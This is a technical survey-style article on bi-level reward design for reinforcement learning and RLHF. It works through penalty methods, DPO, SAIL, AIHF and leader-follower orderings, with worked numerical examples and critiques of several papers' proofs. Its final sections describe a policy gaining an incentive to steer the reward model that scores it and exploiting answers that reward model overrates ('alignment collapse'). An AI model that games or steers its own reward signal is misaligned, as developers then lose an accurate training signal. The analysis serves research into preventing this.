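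The designer raises the reward for answers that the nudged policy gives more often than the ordinary policy does. This adjustment requires two policies but no second derivatives.

| Penalty weight λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 | −0.103 | −0.056 |
| 10 | 0.151 | −0.085 | −0.066 |
| 100 | 0.149 | −0.082 | −0.067 |
| Exact hypergradient | 0.149 | −0.082 | −0.067 |

When developers have to estimate the probabilities from samples, the greater accuracy of a larger λ requires more samples. With λ = 10, the nudged policy gives A 34.7% of the time and the ordinary policy 33.1%. About 2,000 answers from each policy would make the typical sampling error as small as this difference. With λ = 100, the difference is only 0.15 percentage points, and reducing the sampling error to that size takes about 200,000 answers from each.

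A large λ also slows the algorithm down in theory. Shen and colleagues' convergence theorem requires smaller steps as λ grows, and the number of updates needed grows roughly in proportion to λ.

### Two ways to measure the shortfall

Shen and colleagues call the gap above the *value penalty*. Their alternative, the *Bellman penalty*, measures separately for each state how much the policy loses through its choice of action there, assuming that it behaves optimally afterwards.

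Suppose a robot makes two choices in a row, earning 1 for each correct choice, and is equally likely to start at either one. A policy that always chooses wrongly loses 2 if it starts at the first choice and 1 if it starts at the second, so the value penalty is 1.5. The Bellman penalty counts one mistake at a time, so it is 1. These figures ignore discounting and regularisation. In a one-step problem, the two penalties are the same.

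The Bellman penalty requires regularisation but has the advantage of being strongly convex in the policy's action probabilities. Bringing it below δ requires λ to grow only in proportion to 1/√δ, compared with 1/δ for the value penalty. A small Bellman penalty also guarantees that the policy itself is close to the best one, while a small value penalty guarantees this only for the return. Two policies with similar returns can still behave very differently.

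Shen and colleagues call their algorithm PBRL. With either penalty, each round starts by training a policy on the current reward until the policy is nearly optimal. PBRL uses this policy to estimate the penalty's derivative, then takes one step that changes both the reward parameters and a second policy, the nudged one.

### Penalty methods on Atari games

Shen and colleagues tested PBRL on the Atari games Seaquest, BeamRider and MsPacman, comparing it with the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues and with an agent trained on the true game score. A program labelled pairs of 25-step clips by marking the clip with the higher score as preferred. The reward model began with 576 labelled pairs and received 16 new ones at each refit. The algorithm kept only the latest 3,000 pairs.

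The results appear as learning curves without final scores. On Seaquest, PBRL and the 2017 method ended with similar scores, though the 2017 method was less stable during training. On BeamRider and MsPacman, PBRL reached higher scores than the 2017 method, and its best episodes were comparable to those of the agent trained on the true score.

The nudged policy trains partly on the upper-level loss, with a weight that plays the role of 1/λ. The weight started at 0.001 and shrank during training. Shen and colleagues report that training was very sensitive to this weight and that they generally chose it so that the upper-level loss would stabilize. The theory describes how λ affects the final solution, but here the researchers had to find a workable value by experiment.

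They also tried two simpler problems with randomly generated rewards and transitions. In the first, a leader and a follower acted in a world of 100 states, with five actions each. The leader earned more with both versions of PBRL than with a baseline in which each player improved only its own return. The follower's gap fell to zero with penalty weights of only 2 for the value penalty and 7 for the Bellman penalty, much lower than the theory would suggest for a small gap.

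The second problem was reward design for two opponents in a zero-sum game with ten states. The designer could add up to 0.2 to the reward for each combination of state and actions. The lower level was an equilibrium between the players, so the penalty measured how much they could gain by each changing strategy while the other's stayed fixed. Across five random games, PBRL earned the designer more than an earlier gradient method, and both did better than leaving the rewards unchanged.

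### When several policies are optimal

PBRL searches over rewards and policies together, so if several policies are optimal for a reward, it assumes that the agent will follow the one the designer likes best. Without regularisation, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. PBRL can then pair this reward with whichever policy maximises F and treat it as a perfect reward, even though an agent trained on it would learn nothing.

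The designer could instead assume the worst optimal policy or, as Zeng and colleagues do, the optimal policy with the most entropy. If answers A and B have equal rewards and F is the probability of A, the optimistic assumption gives F = 1, the pessimistic one gives F = 0, and the maximum-entropy one gives F = 0.5.

Ties between optimal policies can also leave the penalty without a single derivative. Suppose the left route has reward x and the right route has reward −x. The best return is |x|, and its slope changes from −1 to 1 at x = 0, where both routes are optimal, so the penalty has no single derivative there. Shen and colleagues therefore assume that all optimal policies give the same derivative, which always holds when regularisation leaves only one optimal policy.

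Regularisation removes the ties, but a policy that earns an entropy bonus still sometimes chooses worse actions, and the best reward for this policy may not be best for an agent without the bonus. Zeng and colleagues prove that, as the entropy weight τ shrinks to zero, the best regularised policy approaches the maximum-entropy policy among those that are optimal without regularisation. This suggests starting with a large τ and gradually reducing it.

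### Training everything in one loop

PBRL and PARL have nested loops, since they train a policy nearly to completion before each change to the reward. Zeng and colleagues presented a method with a single loop at AISTATS in May 2026. It keeps an ordinary policy and a nudged policy, as in the penalty method, and estimates the long-run rewards under each. At every iteration, it takes one action with each policy, then makes a small update to the reward, both policies and both estimates.

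The reward update follows the same rule as in the three-answer example. If the nudged policy takes action ā in state s̄ and the ordinary policy takes action a in state s, the reward parameters move in the direction

∇_x F + (1/w)·[ ∇_x r(s̄, ā) − ∇_x r(s, a) ]

where w is 1/λ and ∇_x F is only the direct effect of the reward parameters on F. The step sizes make the policies change faster than the reward, so that they can roughly keep up with it.

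Both w and the entropy weight τ shrink during training, which makes the penalty stricter and brings the problem closer to the original one. In the theorem, w is proportional to k^(−3/20) and τ to k^(−1/20) after k iterations, so both shrink very slowly. After a million iterations, w has fallen to about an eighth of its initial value and τ to about half. Reducing τ tenfold would take 10²⁰ iterations. In the grid-world experiment, Zeng and colleagues chose the shrinking weights by hand.

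### The grid world and the tweets

In the 10 × 10 grid world, the upper level places a goal, and the agent's reward in each cell is minus the squared distance to it. The designer wants the goal near the centre but also wants the agent to favour moving down and right. Zeng and colleagues weighted the preference for moving down and right heavily enough to make the bottom-right corner the best place for the goal, and their algorithm found that location.

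One baseline, Partial SGD, ignores how the policy responds to the reward. In this problem, the goal's position directly affects only its distance from the centre, so Partial SGD moves the goal towards the centre however much the designer values the agent's direction. It failed to reach the best value. Since the researchers could calculate the upper objective exactly, this failure is clear evidence that the policy's response matters in this problem, though they designed the problem to make it matter. A nested-loop version of the algorithm progressed more slowly than the single-loop version. Versions with a constant entropy weight also ended with worse solutions, whether the weight was large or small.

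The second experiment trained a small language model to write positive tweets. The language model and the reward model were both four-layer transformers. A rule-based program replaced human labelers. It scored the sentiment of each text from −1 to 1 and labeled the higher-scoring text in each pair as preferred. The comparison included standard RLHF and Partial SGD, which here alternated between updating the reward model and the language model after every pair.

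Zeng and colleagues report that their method produced more positive text than the baselines, and substantially more than standard RLHF. They give the results as curves, which show the sentiment of the generated text rather than the upper objective. The upper objective is how well the reward model predicts preferences, and the researchers could not easily compute it. The entropy weight was zero throughout, so the experiment did not test gradually reducing that weight, which the theory relies on.

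The paper's formula for this upper objective has the wrong sign. It minimises the expected log-probability of the recorded choices, which would train the reward model to predict those choices as badly as possible. PARL correctly maximises the same quantity, and Shen and colleagues minimise its negative. The tweets became more positive, so the wrong sign is probably a misprint.

### Comparing the guarantees

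The theorems for these methods bound the resources needed to make the squared length of a gradient smaller than a target ε. For most methods, that gradient is the hypergradient. For PBRL, it is the gradient of the penalised objective at a fixed λ, ignoring any part that would push the reward or policy outside its allowed set. The comparison also includes the methods from *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* by Thoma and colleagues (2024) and *On the Sample Complexity Bounds in Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* by Gaur and colleagues (2025). Their sample counts come from the comparison by Zeng and colleagues. The table leaves out logarithmic factors.

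| Method | Lower level | Loops | Cost of reaching ε | Extra samples to halve ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | PL condition assumed | Nested | 1/ε reward updates | – |
| Shen and colleagues | Regularised | Nested | λ/ε updates | – |
| Thoma and colleagues | Regularised | Nested | 1/ε⁴ samples | 16 times |
| Yang and colleagues | Regularised | Nested | 1/ε^3.5 samples | 11 times |
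| Gaur and colleagues | Regularised | Nested | 1/ε³ samples | 8 times |
| Zeng and colleagues, fixed entropy weight | Regularised | Single | 1/ε³ samples | 8 times |
| Zeng and colleagues, shrinking entropy weight | Original | Single | 1/ε¹⁰ samples | 1,024 times |

The first two rows give the number of updates, each of which involves training a policy, so they are not comparable with the sample counts below them. The method of Chakraborty and colleagues also requires second derivatives, which the other methods avoid.

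Removing the regularisation takes many more samples because the PL condition weakens as the entropy weight shrinks, so poor policies can have smaller gradients to follow. Reducing the bound tenfold takes ten billion times as many samples. These are worst-case bounds with unspecified constants, and an algorithm may do much better on a particular problem.

With the single loop, the designer doesn't have to choose the target ε in advance. A nested method needs ε to decide how long to train the policy each time, and running that method for longer does not reduce the error further.

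### What a stationary point promises

All these theorems concern stationary points, where the relevant gradient is zero or nearly zero. If that gradient is the hypergradient, no small change to the reward improves the upper objective at an appreciable rate, though a much better reward may exist further away.

In the three-answer example, suppose B's reward starts at 10 instead of 1.5. The policy then gives B 99.98% of the time, for an average value of 0.40. Raising A's reward would eventually bring the average close to 1, but A is so rare that a small increase has almost no effect. The squared length of the hypergradient is about 0.000000009. An algorithm that stops when this falls below 0.00000001 could stop immediately, with a worse policy than the one produced by the original reward of 1.5.

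The problem is more severe without regularisation. Suppose there are only two answers, A and B, the designer wants A, and x is A's reward minus B's. An agent without an entropy bonus always gives A if x is positive and always gives B if x is negative, so the upper objective is flat on both sides of zero and jumps at zero. Every negative x is therefore a stationary point, even though it always produces the wrong answer. In larger problems with finitely many states and actions, small changes to the reward also usually leave the optimal policy unchanged, so if F depends only on the policy, almost every reward is a stationary point.

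Zeng and colleagues exclude such jumps by assuming that the Hessian is invertible for all policy parameters and all entropy weights, including zero. But their analysis uses softmax policies, which turn a score for each action into a probability. Adding the same number to every score in a state leaves the policy unchanged, so the Hessian always has a zero eigenvalue and is never invertible. Their theorem for the unregularised problem, as stated, therefore does not apply to the softmax policies they analyse.

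Gradually reducing the entropy weight can still be useful. At x = −1, the upper objective in the two-answer example has a slope of 0.20 when τ = 1, but only 0.0005 when τ = 0.1. An algorithm that starts with a large τ can therefore move x above zero before the slope disappears, instead of getting stuck below zero as it would with a small τ. A designer can also start from several rewards and compare the resulting policies on the upper objective. This would expose a bad stationary point that the hypergradient cannot reveal.

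## When can the two levels be merged into one?

Much of the difficulty in bi-level reward design comes from estimating how a trained policy would change if the reward changed. For a language model that gives one answer per prompt under a KL penalty, an exact formula gives the best policy for any reward. Developers can also invert the formula to find the reward for which a given policy is best. They then need no separate reward model, and only one level of optimisation remains.

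### Direct preference optimisation

As derived earlier, a reward r and its best policy π* under a KL penalty of weight β satisfy, for each prompt s and answer a,

r(s, a) = β·log( π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) + β·log Z(s)

The first term depends on how much likelier the trained model is than the reference model to give this answer, which developers can calculate. Nobody can calculate Z(s), but it is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels from the reward differences that the Bradley-Terry model uses:

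r(s, a) − r(s, b) = β·log( π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) − β·log( π*(b|s)/π_ref(b|s) )

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts this difference into the preference loss. Each recorded comparison then contributes

−log σ( β·log[ π_θ(chosen)/π_ref(chosen) ] − β·log[ π_θ(rejected)/π_ref(rejected) ] )

where θ stands for the weights of the language model. Developers minimise this loss directly, without fitting a reward model or running reinforcement learning. Each step makes the chosen answer likelier relative to the rejected one. The step is larger when the model's implied reward predicts the person's choice badly.

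Suppose people prefer A to B in 73% of comparisons, the reference model gives A 10% of the time, and β = 1. Standard RLHF fits a reward gap of 1 between A and B, and policy training then raises the probability of A to 23%. DPO gives the same policy, because log(0.23/0.10) − log(0.77/0.90) is also about 1.

Dropping Z(s) loses no information about people's choices. Zeng, Viano and colleagues note that comparisons determine a unique reward only if someone fixes the reward of one reference answer. DPO instead uses the version of the reward for which Z(s) = 1.

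### The conditions for merging

Shen and colleagues describe a special case in which the bi-level version of RLHF takes almost the same form as DPO. In this case, the agent makes a single decision, the lower level has a KL penalty, and the policy is tabular, so it can set the probability of every answer to every prompt separately.

When an agent makes several decisions in a row, the formula for the reward gains extra terms:

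r(s, a) = β·log( π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) + V*(s) − γ·E[ V*(s′) ]

Here V* is the best long-run reward from a state, including the KL penalty, and s′ is the next state. Two clips from an Atari game usually pass through different states, so these terms do not cancel when people compare the clips. They do cancel if both runs start in the same state, continue to the end and involve no randomness apart from the agent's choices. The sum then reduces to V* at the starting state, as in potential-based shaping. A language model that writes an answer word by word meets these conditions, so treating the whole answer as one action is harmless.

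Without the KL penalty, the policy would not determine the reward, because every reward that scores A higher than B would induce the same policy, which always outputs A.

The policy has to be flexible because the formula describes the best of all possible policies, which a restricted model may not be able to reach. Suppose a small model cannot distinguish two equally common prompts, so it must give A with the same probability to both. People prefer A in 95% of comparisons on one prompt and 27% on the other, so the reward gaps are 3 and −1. The reference model gives A half the time, and β = 1. Standard RLHF with an accurate reward model averages the gaps to get 1, so its policy gives A 73% of the time, which maximises the true reward minus the KL penalty. DPO averages the percentages instead, so its policy gives A 61% of the time and misses that maximum.

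Even when all these conditions hold, DPO differs from the bi-level problem because it uses a fixed dataset of comparisons, whereas in the bi-level problem people compare answers produced by the current policy. DPO therefore merges the two stages of standard RLHF but does not capture the policy's effect on the data, as PARL was meant to.

### SAIL

Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, put this feedback back. They start from the PARL objective with a KL penalty and replace the reward with its formula in terms of the policy. Let w be the answer a person chooses and l the one they reject. The objective is to maximise

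J(θ) = E[ F_θ ], where F_θ = log σ( β·log[ π_θ(w)/π_ref(w) ] − β·log[ π_θ(l)/π_ref(l) ] )

and the policy π_θ itself produces both answers. Its derivative has two terms:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇F_θ ] + E[ F_θ·( ∇log π_θ(w) + ∇log π_θ(l) ) ]

The first term is the DPO derivative, calculated on fresh answers. The second is the sampling term, which in PARL required knowing how a fully trained policy would respond to a change in the reward. Here, developers adjust the policy directly and can calculate ∇log π_θ for the current model with standard software, so they need neither second derivatives nor an inner round of training. Ding and colleagues, several of whom also wrote PARL, write that PARL's approximations of the hypergradient can be arbitrarily bad.

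SAIL interprets the sampling term as encouraging the policy to explore diverse answers. But rewriting the problem does not remove the bias of the preference loss. In the earlier example, where people choose the good answer 90% of the time, DPO trains a policy to give the good answer 90% of the time, while SAIL's objective is highest when the policy gives it 75% of the time.

New answers also need to be labeled. To avoid paying for these labels, Ding and colleagues let the language model label some pairs itself, using the preferences its implied reward predicts. This adds a third term to the derivative, because changing the model now also changes the labels.

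Labels that the model generates itself contain no new information about people. If the model predicts that people prefer A with probability p and also supplies the labels, the expected log-probability of those labels is p·log p + (1 − p)·log(1 − p). This rises with the model's confidence, from −0.69 at p = 50% to −0.58 at 73% and −0.20 at 95%, and it rises just as much when the model favors the wrong answer. For a fixed pair of answers, training on these labels therefore strengthens whatever preference the model already has.

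### What the SAIL experiments found

Ding and colleagues tested three variants. All of them mix standard DPO training with some new data and add the matching derivative terms.

- DDP takes answers from the dataset and lets the model label them.
- DPP lets the model both write and label new answers.
- DPR lets the model write new answers and has a separate reward model label them.

The first experiments used Qwen1.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, and 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 judged each model's answers against the chosen answers in the dataset. Compared with DPO, DDP raised the win rate by 3.9 percentage points and took 12% longer to train, DPP raised it by 11.6 points and took 86% longer, and DPR raised it by 11.4 points and took 189% longer. These are the best results from a search over how much new data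 to mix in and how strongly to weight the added terms. DPP became unstable when more than 30% of the data was new or the weight was above 0.4.

Ding and colleagues then trained Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3 (8 billion) on UltraFeedback, a dataset for improving general answer quality. MT-Bench is a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 Turbo scores out of 10.

| Method | Phi-3 win rate | Llama-3 win rate | Phi-3 MT-Bench | Llama-3 MT-Bench |
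|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 31.3% | 34.0% | 8.26 | 8.10 |
| DPO | 34.2% | 39.1% | 8.44 | 8.05 |
| DDP | 40.9% | 36.4% | 8.15 | 8.08 |
| DPP | 46.7% | 50.4% | 8.55 | 8.33 |
| DPR | 42.3% | 47.2% | 8.37 | 8.61 |

The variants that generate new answers have clearly higher win rates than DPO, although the differences on MT-Bench are small and DPR scores below DPO on Phi-3. Ding and colleagues conclude that all three variants beat DPO on win rate, but DDP has a lower win rate than DPO on Llama-3. DDP also separates chosen from rejected answers by the widest margin on both models. They suspect that it overfits to the kind of answers in the dataset, which is plausible because DDP makes the model more confident about those answers without adding new information.

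Ding and colleagues claim in their abstract that SAIL significantly improves on the best iterative RLHF methods. Their experiments don't establish this, because they left iterative DPO and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, out of their main comparisons because of their cost. The comparison with DPO also doesn't separate the benefit of fresh answers from that of the sampling term. Running DPO on the same mixture of old and new answers would separate the two.

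### Does SAIL converge?

In *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyse SAIL for a simpler kind of policy. Each answer has a fixed list of features, and the policy gives it a probability proportional to exp(θ·features). This corresponds to training only the last layer of a language model. They also keep θ within a fixed distance of its starting point, the reference model's parameters θ₀, and assume that any change in θ has at least some minimum effect on the policy.

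According to the paper's first theorem, SAIL's objective is strongly concave near the reference model. A strongly concave function curves downwards everywhere, so it has a single peak and gradient methods can reach it quickly. The theorem covers policies for which β times the distance from the reference model's parameters θ₀ is below about 0.174. In this region, the implied reward never gives either response more than a 59% chance of being preferred.

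But the proof adds a bound that it should subtract, and a small example contradicts the theorem. Suppose the model can give a short, a medium or a long answer, with features −1, 0 and 1. The reference model has θ = 0 and gives each answer a third of the time. People prefer the short and long answers to the medium one 90% of the time and have no preference between short and long. With β = 0.1, SAIL's objective is −0.693 at θ = 0 but −0.683 at both θ = −1 and θ = 1. A concave function cannot dip between two higher points, so the objective is not concave in the region that the theorem covers, which includes all three values of θ.

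To fix this, Wu and colleagues subtract a second penalty, γ times the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy. This penalty reverses the order of the two models in the usual one, and it grows quickly as the policy stops giving answers that the reference model often gives. The sign error also affects their formula for how large γ must be. A large enough γ still makes the objective strongly concave on a bounded set, because the penalty curves upward everywhere. But in the example with three lengths, the single peak would then be at θ = 0, so the best policy would be the reference model.

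For this penalised objective, they prove that the number of samples needed to come within ε of the best value grows roughly as (1/ε)·log(1/ε), so halving ε takes a little more than twice as many samples. The proof works only if the objective's greatest curvature is less than about 1.62 times its least, which is very restrictive. Textbook results for strongly concave functions would allow any ratio, though a larger ratio slows convergence.

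They also prove a weaker result for the original SAIL objective that does not require concavity. If the objective is smooth and the estimates of its derivative are unbiased with limited noise, SAIL approaches a stationary point. The bound on the number of samples it needs grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε³ for general bi-level methods. As with the methods in the previous section, the stationary point may be poor. In the example, the reference model (θ = 0) is a stationary point of the original objective, so exact gradient steps that start there would never leave it.

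Their experiments found a smaller advantage for plain SAIL over DPO than Ding and colleagues had reported. On UltraFeedback, with GPT-4 as judge and ties counted separately, the win rates were:

| Model | DPO | SAIL | SAIL with the second penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (0.5B) | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 11% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 22% | 23% | 34% |

The second penalty made a larger difference than SAIL itself, but win rates alone may exaggerate the penalty's benefit. On Phi-3, plain SAIL tied in 60% of comparisons, and GPT-4 gave its answers a slightly better average score than those of the version with the second penalty. When Wu and colleagues trained only the last layer of Phi-3, as in their theory, the second penalty raised the win rate from 16% to 23% but also the loss rate from 40% to 43%.

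### When the source of preferences is wrong

SAIL treats the source of the labels as correct. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (Li, Gaur and Aggarwal, February 2026) considers a source that can be systematically wrong, for instance because annotators favour long answers. It assumes that the probability of each choice may be off by up to ρ in either direction, and minimises the loss under the worst such errors.

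This worst case has a simple formula. Suppose the policy implies a reward gap of u between two answers, and people prefer the first with probability p. The loss is −p·log σ(u) − (1 − p)·log σ(−u). Because log σ(u) − log σ(−u) = u, lowering p by ρ raises the loss by ρ·u. The worst error always goes against the answer that the policy favours, so

worst-case loss = SAIL loss + ρ · (average size of the implied reward gap)

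For example, with a gap of 1 and p = 0.73, the loss is 0.58. If p could be off by 0.1, the worst-case loss is 0.68. The added term penalizes large implied gaps, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

The average is taken over pairs that the policy itself produces, which complicates the optimisation. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal consider the same kind of policy as Wu and colleagues, with finitely many answers, and prove that their algorithm finds a policy close to a nearly stationary point. The number of labelled pairs it needs grows roughly as 1/ε². Setting ρ = 0 gives the same guarantee for SAIL. The proof assumes that the SAIL loss is smooth.

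The experiment used synthetic prompts with 12 possible answers each, and training labels that favoured answers with a certain style when it conflicted with quality. With errors of up to 0.075, the robust method lowered the worst-case loss from 0.6960 to 0.6932. Its loss under the correct preferences was slightly higher than SAIL's (0.6931 compared with 0.6923).

However, 0.6931 is log 2, the loss of a model that predicts 50% for every comparison. The average gap in the log-ratios (before multiplying by β) had fallen from 0.49 to 0.0025, so the robust policy had hardly moved from the reference model. Wrong labels had little effect on it because it learned almost nothing from any labels. Plain SAIL had not learned much either, since its loss was only 0.0008 lower.

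### Learning from demonstrations and preferences together

Developers usually have demonstrations as well as comparisons. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment*, point out that standard RLHF uses them in separate stages. An earlier version of their work, *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024), calls the joint alternative AIHF. It has two levels:

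- Upper level: choose the reward parameters x to maximise α·E[ log π*(demonstrated answer) ] + E[ log σ( r_x(chosen) − r_x(rejected) ) ].
- Lower level: π* is the best policy for r_x under a KL penalty.

With α = 0, the upper level no longer involves the policy. Developers can fit the reward once and then train the policy, which is standard RLHF. With α above 0, a demonstration is evidence about the reward only through the policy that the reward induces. The derivative of its log-probability is

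(1/β)·( ∇r_x(demonstrated answer) − E[ ∇r_x(answer from π*) ] )

This raises the reward of expert-written text and lowers the reward of the policy's current outputs, so the algorithm has to keep sampling from the policy as the reward changes.

Suppose experts give answer A 90% of the time, people prefer A to B in 73% of comparisons, and β = 1. In the standard process, imitation produces a reference model that gives A 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning on a reward gap of 1 then raises this to 96%, higher than either source's percentage. If AIHF starts from a reference model that gives each answer half the time and sets α = 1, it averages the two percentages and gives A 82% of the time. The average is the better estimate if both sources are noisy reports of the same preference. A developer who wants the best answer as often as possible might prefer 96%.

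Developers can also merge the two levels by replacing the reward with its formula in terms of the policy. The upper objective then becomes an ordinary imitation objective plus the DPO objective, both on fixed data, so developers no longer need to sample from the policy.

*Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* reports results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on six tests, including science questions, mathematics and truthfulness. The average score was 59.5% before preference training, 63.2% with DPO, 64.3% with Direct AIHF, which has no separate reward model, and 64.8% with full AIHF. Direct AIHF achieved about 70% of full AIHF's improvement over DPO. More than half of full AIHF's improvement over DPO came from the truthfulness test, where it scored 58.4% and DPO scored 53.2%. The ranking of the two AIHF versions is uncertain because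 their averages differ by only half a percentage point on a single model.

### When two stages are enough

Standard RLHF already finds the best policy under three conditions:

- People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the reward model can represent their true reward.
- There are enough comparisons, and they link all the answers that the reference model can give, either directly or through other answers.
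- Developers minimise the preference loss exactly and then find the exact best policy.

Under the first two conditions, minimising the preference loss recovers the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect the policy. Exact policy training then maximises the true reward minus the KL penalty. If the designer wants to maximise that same quantity, no other reward can produce a better policy. DPO gives the same result if the policy is flexible enough. The PARL and SAIL objectives can do worse, as the example with 75% and 90% shows.

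If the reward model cannot represent the true reward, its best fit depends on which answers people compare, so the policy's influence on the data matters. In the earlier example with answers of one, two and ten paragraphs, small steps with fresh labels raised the average quality from −0.68 to 0.55. Even a designer who knew the true values and chose x to maximise average quality directly could reach only about 0.56, so a more complete derivative could have improved the result very little.

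Gaps in the data also call for new labels, because rearranging the levels cannot supply the missing information. If people compare only the answers with one and two paragraphs, the DPO loss depends only on how often the policy gives one relative to the other. With β = 1, a policy that gives them 27% and 73% of the time has the lowest possible loss, but so does a policy that gives the ten-paragraph answer 99% of the time and splits the remaining 1% in the same ratio. Standard RLHF has the same problem, because the comparisons don't determine the reward of the ten-paragraph answer.

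When policy training is inexact, the upper level can help without any new labels. Suppose developers always stop training early, when the log-odds of a good answer have moved only halfway to their optimal value. If the starting model gives the good answer half the time, a correct reward gap of 2.2 produces a policy that gives it 75% of the time. A designer who wants 90% can double the reward gap to 4.4. Limited agents can benefit from a reward other than the true one for the same reason. But merging fails in this case, because the formula that replaces the reward assumes that the policy is exactly optimal.

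### What merging loses

A separate reward model lets developers check what training will encourage. For example, they can find that it scores a ten-paragraph answer far too high before they train a policy with it. After DPO, they can still calculate an implied reward from the trained model and the reference model, but by then the policy has already changed.

The implied reward may also be less accurate. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* compares reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The reward implied by DPO was right 51% of the time, about as often as guessing. A separate reward model trained on comparisons was right 71% of the time, and AIHF's reward model was right 73% of the time. AIHF's advantage came almost entirely from reasoning questions. Another DPO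 model might do better, but the result shows that DPO can improve on its starting model and still imply a poor reward.

Developers can also reuse a separate reward model. It can score answers to unlabelled prompts, as it did for InstructGPT, help train another language model, or choose the best of several answers. DPO trains only on labelled pairs. SAIL needs labels for the new answers its policy writes, and its DPR variant gets them from a separate reward model.

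## Does the policy answer to the reward model, or the reward model to the policy?

In reward design, the designer commits to a reward and the policy responds to it. In iterative RLHF, the reward model also depends on the policy, because developers refit it to the policy's current outputs. Some researchers therefore make the policy the leader and the reward model the follower. This changes what the upper level maximises and gives the policy an incentive to influence the model that scores it.

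### Two orders of play

Let x be the parameters of the reward model and θ those of the policy. J(x, θ) is the average score that the reward model gives the policy's answers, minus the KL penalty. L(x, θ) is the reward model's average loss on those answers.

| | Reward leads | Policy leads |
|---|---|---|
| Upper level | choose x to maximise F(x, θ*(x)) | choose θ to maximise J(x*(θ), θ) |
| Lower level | θ*(x) maximises J(x, θ) | x*(θ) minimises L(x, θ) |

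When the reward is the leader, the upper-level objective F is the designer's objective, but when the policy is the leader, it is the score from a reward model that developers have refitted to the policy's own answers.

Reward design follows the first order. This order also fits a provider who supplies a reward model for steering other people's language models, as in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026). The second order fits a developer who retrains the reward model almost to convergence on the policy's latest answers before each small change to the policy. Iterative RLHF usually trains the policy and the reward model each for a long time against the other's last version, so it matches neither order exactly.

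STA-RLHF, which Makar-Limanov and colleagues presented in 2024, is named after Stackelberg games, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. Here the language model is the leader and the reward model is the follower. According to the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), SPAC (2024) keeps these roles but replaces the nested updates with a simpler procedure in which both sides learn at comparable speeds. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a game without a reward model, in which the leader and the follower are both policies and the follower improves on the leader's answers.

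The choice of leader had come up earlier in robotics. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar, 2020) studies a policy that trains inside a learned simulator, while the simulator learns from the policy's experience. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) considers both a policy that leads a learned reward and a learned reward that leads a policy. In both papers, the leader's update leaves out the follower's response. Rajeswaran and colleagues call this a first-order approximation and point to its success in other kinds of training. The leader and follower then differ only in speed, with the follower training almost to convergence while the leader takes small steps.

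Neither the policy nor the reward model is always the better leader. Sikchi and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to imitate an expert. When the expert began hopping backwards partway through training, the robot adapted faster with the policy as leader, because the reward model learned only from current behaviour. With the reward model as leader, it also learned from all past behaviour and had to unlearn the old goal. But when the researchers instead made the robot 20% heavier, it adapted faster with the reward model as leader.

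If the leader does account for the follower's response, the two orders can produce different policies. For example, a reward model might give every answer the same score x, with each refit setting x to the average true value of the policy's answers. A good answer is worth 1 and a bad one 0, the reference model gives each half the time, and β = 1. With the reward as leader, every x produces the same policy, which gives good answers 50% of the time. Iterative RLHF also stays at 50%, because all answers get the same score. With the policy as leader, giving good answers more often raises x at the next refit, and the best policy gives them 73% of the time.

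### How today's answers change tomorrow's reward model

Gauthier and colleagues work out what a policy would learn from if its training included this effect. They begin with a reward model that learns from numerical ratings, by minimising the average of ½(r(y) − U(y))² over the policy's answers y, possibly with a regularisation term. U(y) is the true utility of an answer. By the chain rule, the derivative of the leader's objective has two parts:

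dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂x)·(dx*/dθ)

The first term is the usual policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second is the *parameter-steering* term, which describes how the policy's answers affect its score by changing the next reward model. PARL's sampling term describes the opposite effect, how the reward changes the policy's answers.

Implicit differentiation gives the response of the reward model:

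dx*/dθ = E[ I(y)·∇log π(y) ], where I(y) = −H⁻¹·∇ℓ(y)

Here ℓ(y) is the reward model's loss on answer y, ∇ℓ(y) is its derivative with respect to x, and H is the Hessian of L with respect to x. I(y), which statisticians call an *influence function*, measures how the fitted parameters would move if one training example counted slightly more. In the example with a single score, the fitted x is an average. If x is 0.5, an answer worth 1 has an influence of 0.5, and an answer worth 0 has an influence of −0.5.

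A shift in the reward model's parameters then changes the scores of all the policy's answers. Let g be the average derivative of those scores with respect to x. Putting the pieces together gives

dJ/dθ = E[ ( r(y) + g·I(y) )·∇log π(y) ] − (derivative of the KL penalty)

This is the formula for ordinary policy training, but with r(y) + g·I(y) in place of the reward. Gauthier and colleagues call this sum the implicit effective reward. In the example, g is 1, so a good answer has an effective reward of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and a bad one has 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. These are the true values, although the reward model gives both answers 0.5.

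### Alignment collapse

Standard policy training leaves out the steering term. Gauthier and colleagues think this leads to what they call *alignment collapse*, in which the policy exploits answers that the reward model overrates, and repeated refitting fails to bring it to the leader's best policy.

The paper explains the failure in two ways. According to the main text, retraining on the exploitative answers reinforces the reward model's errors. According to an appendix, the reward model may correct an error, but only after the policy has moved on to other answers that the reward model scores inaccurately. The second explanation is easier to reconcile with accurate labels, since refitting to true ratings would normally lower the score of an overrated answer.

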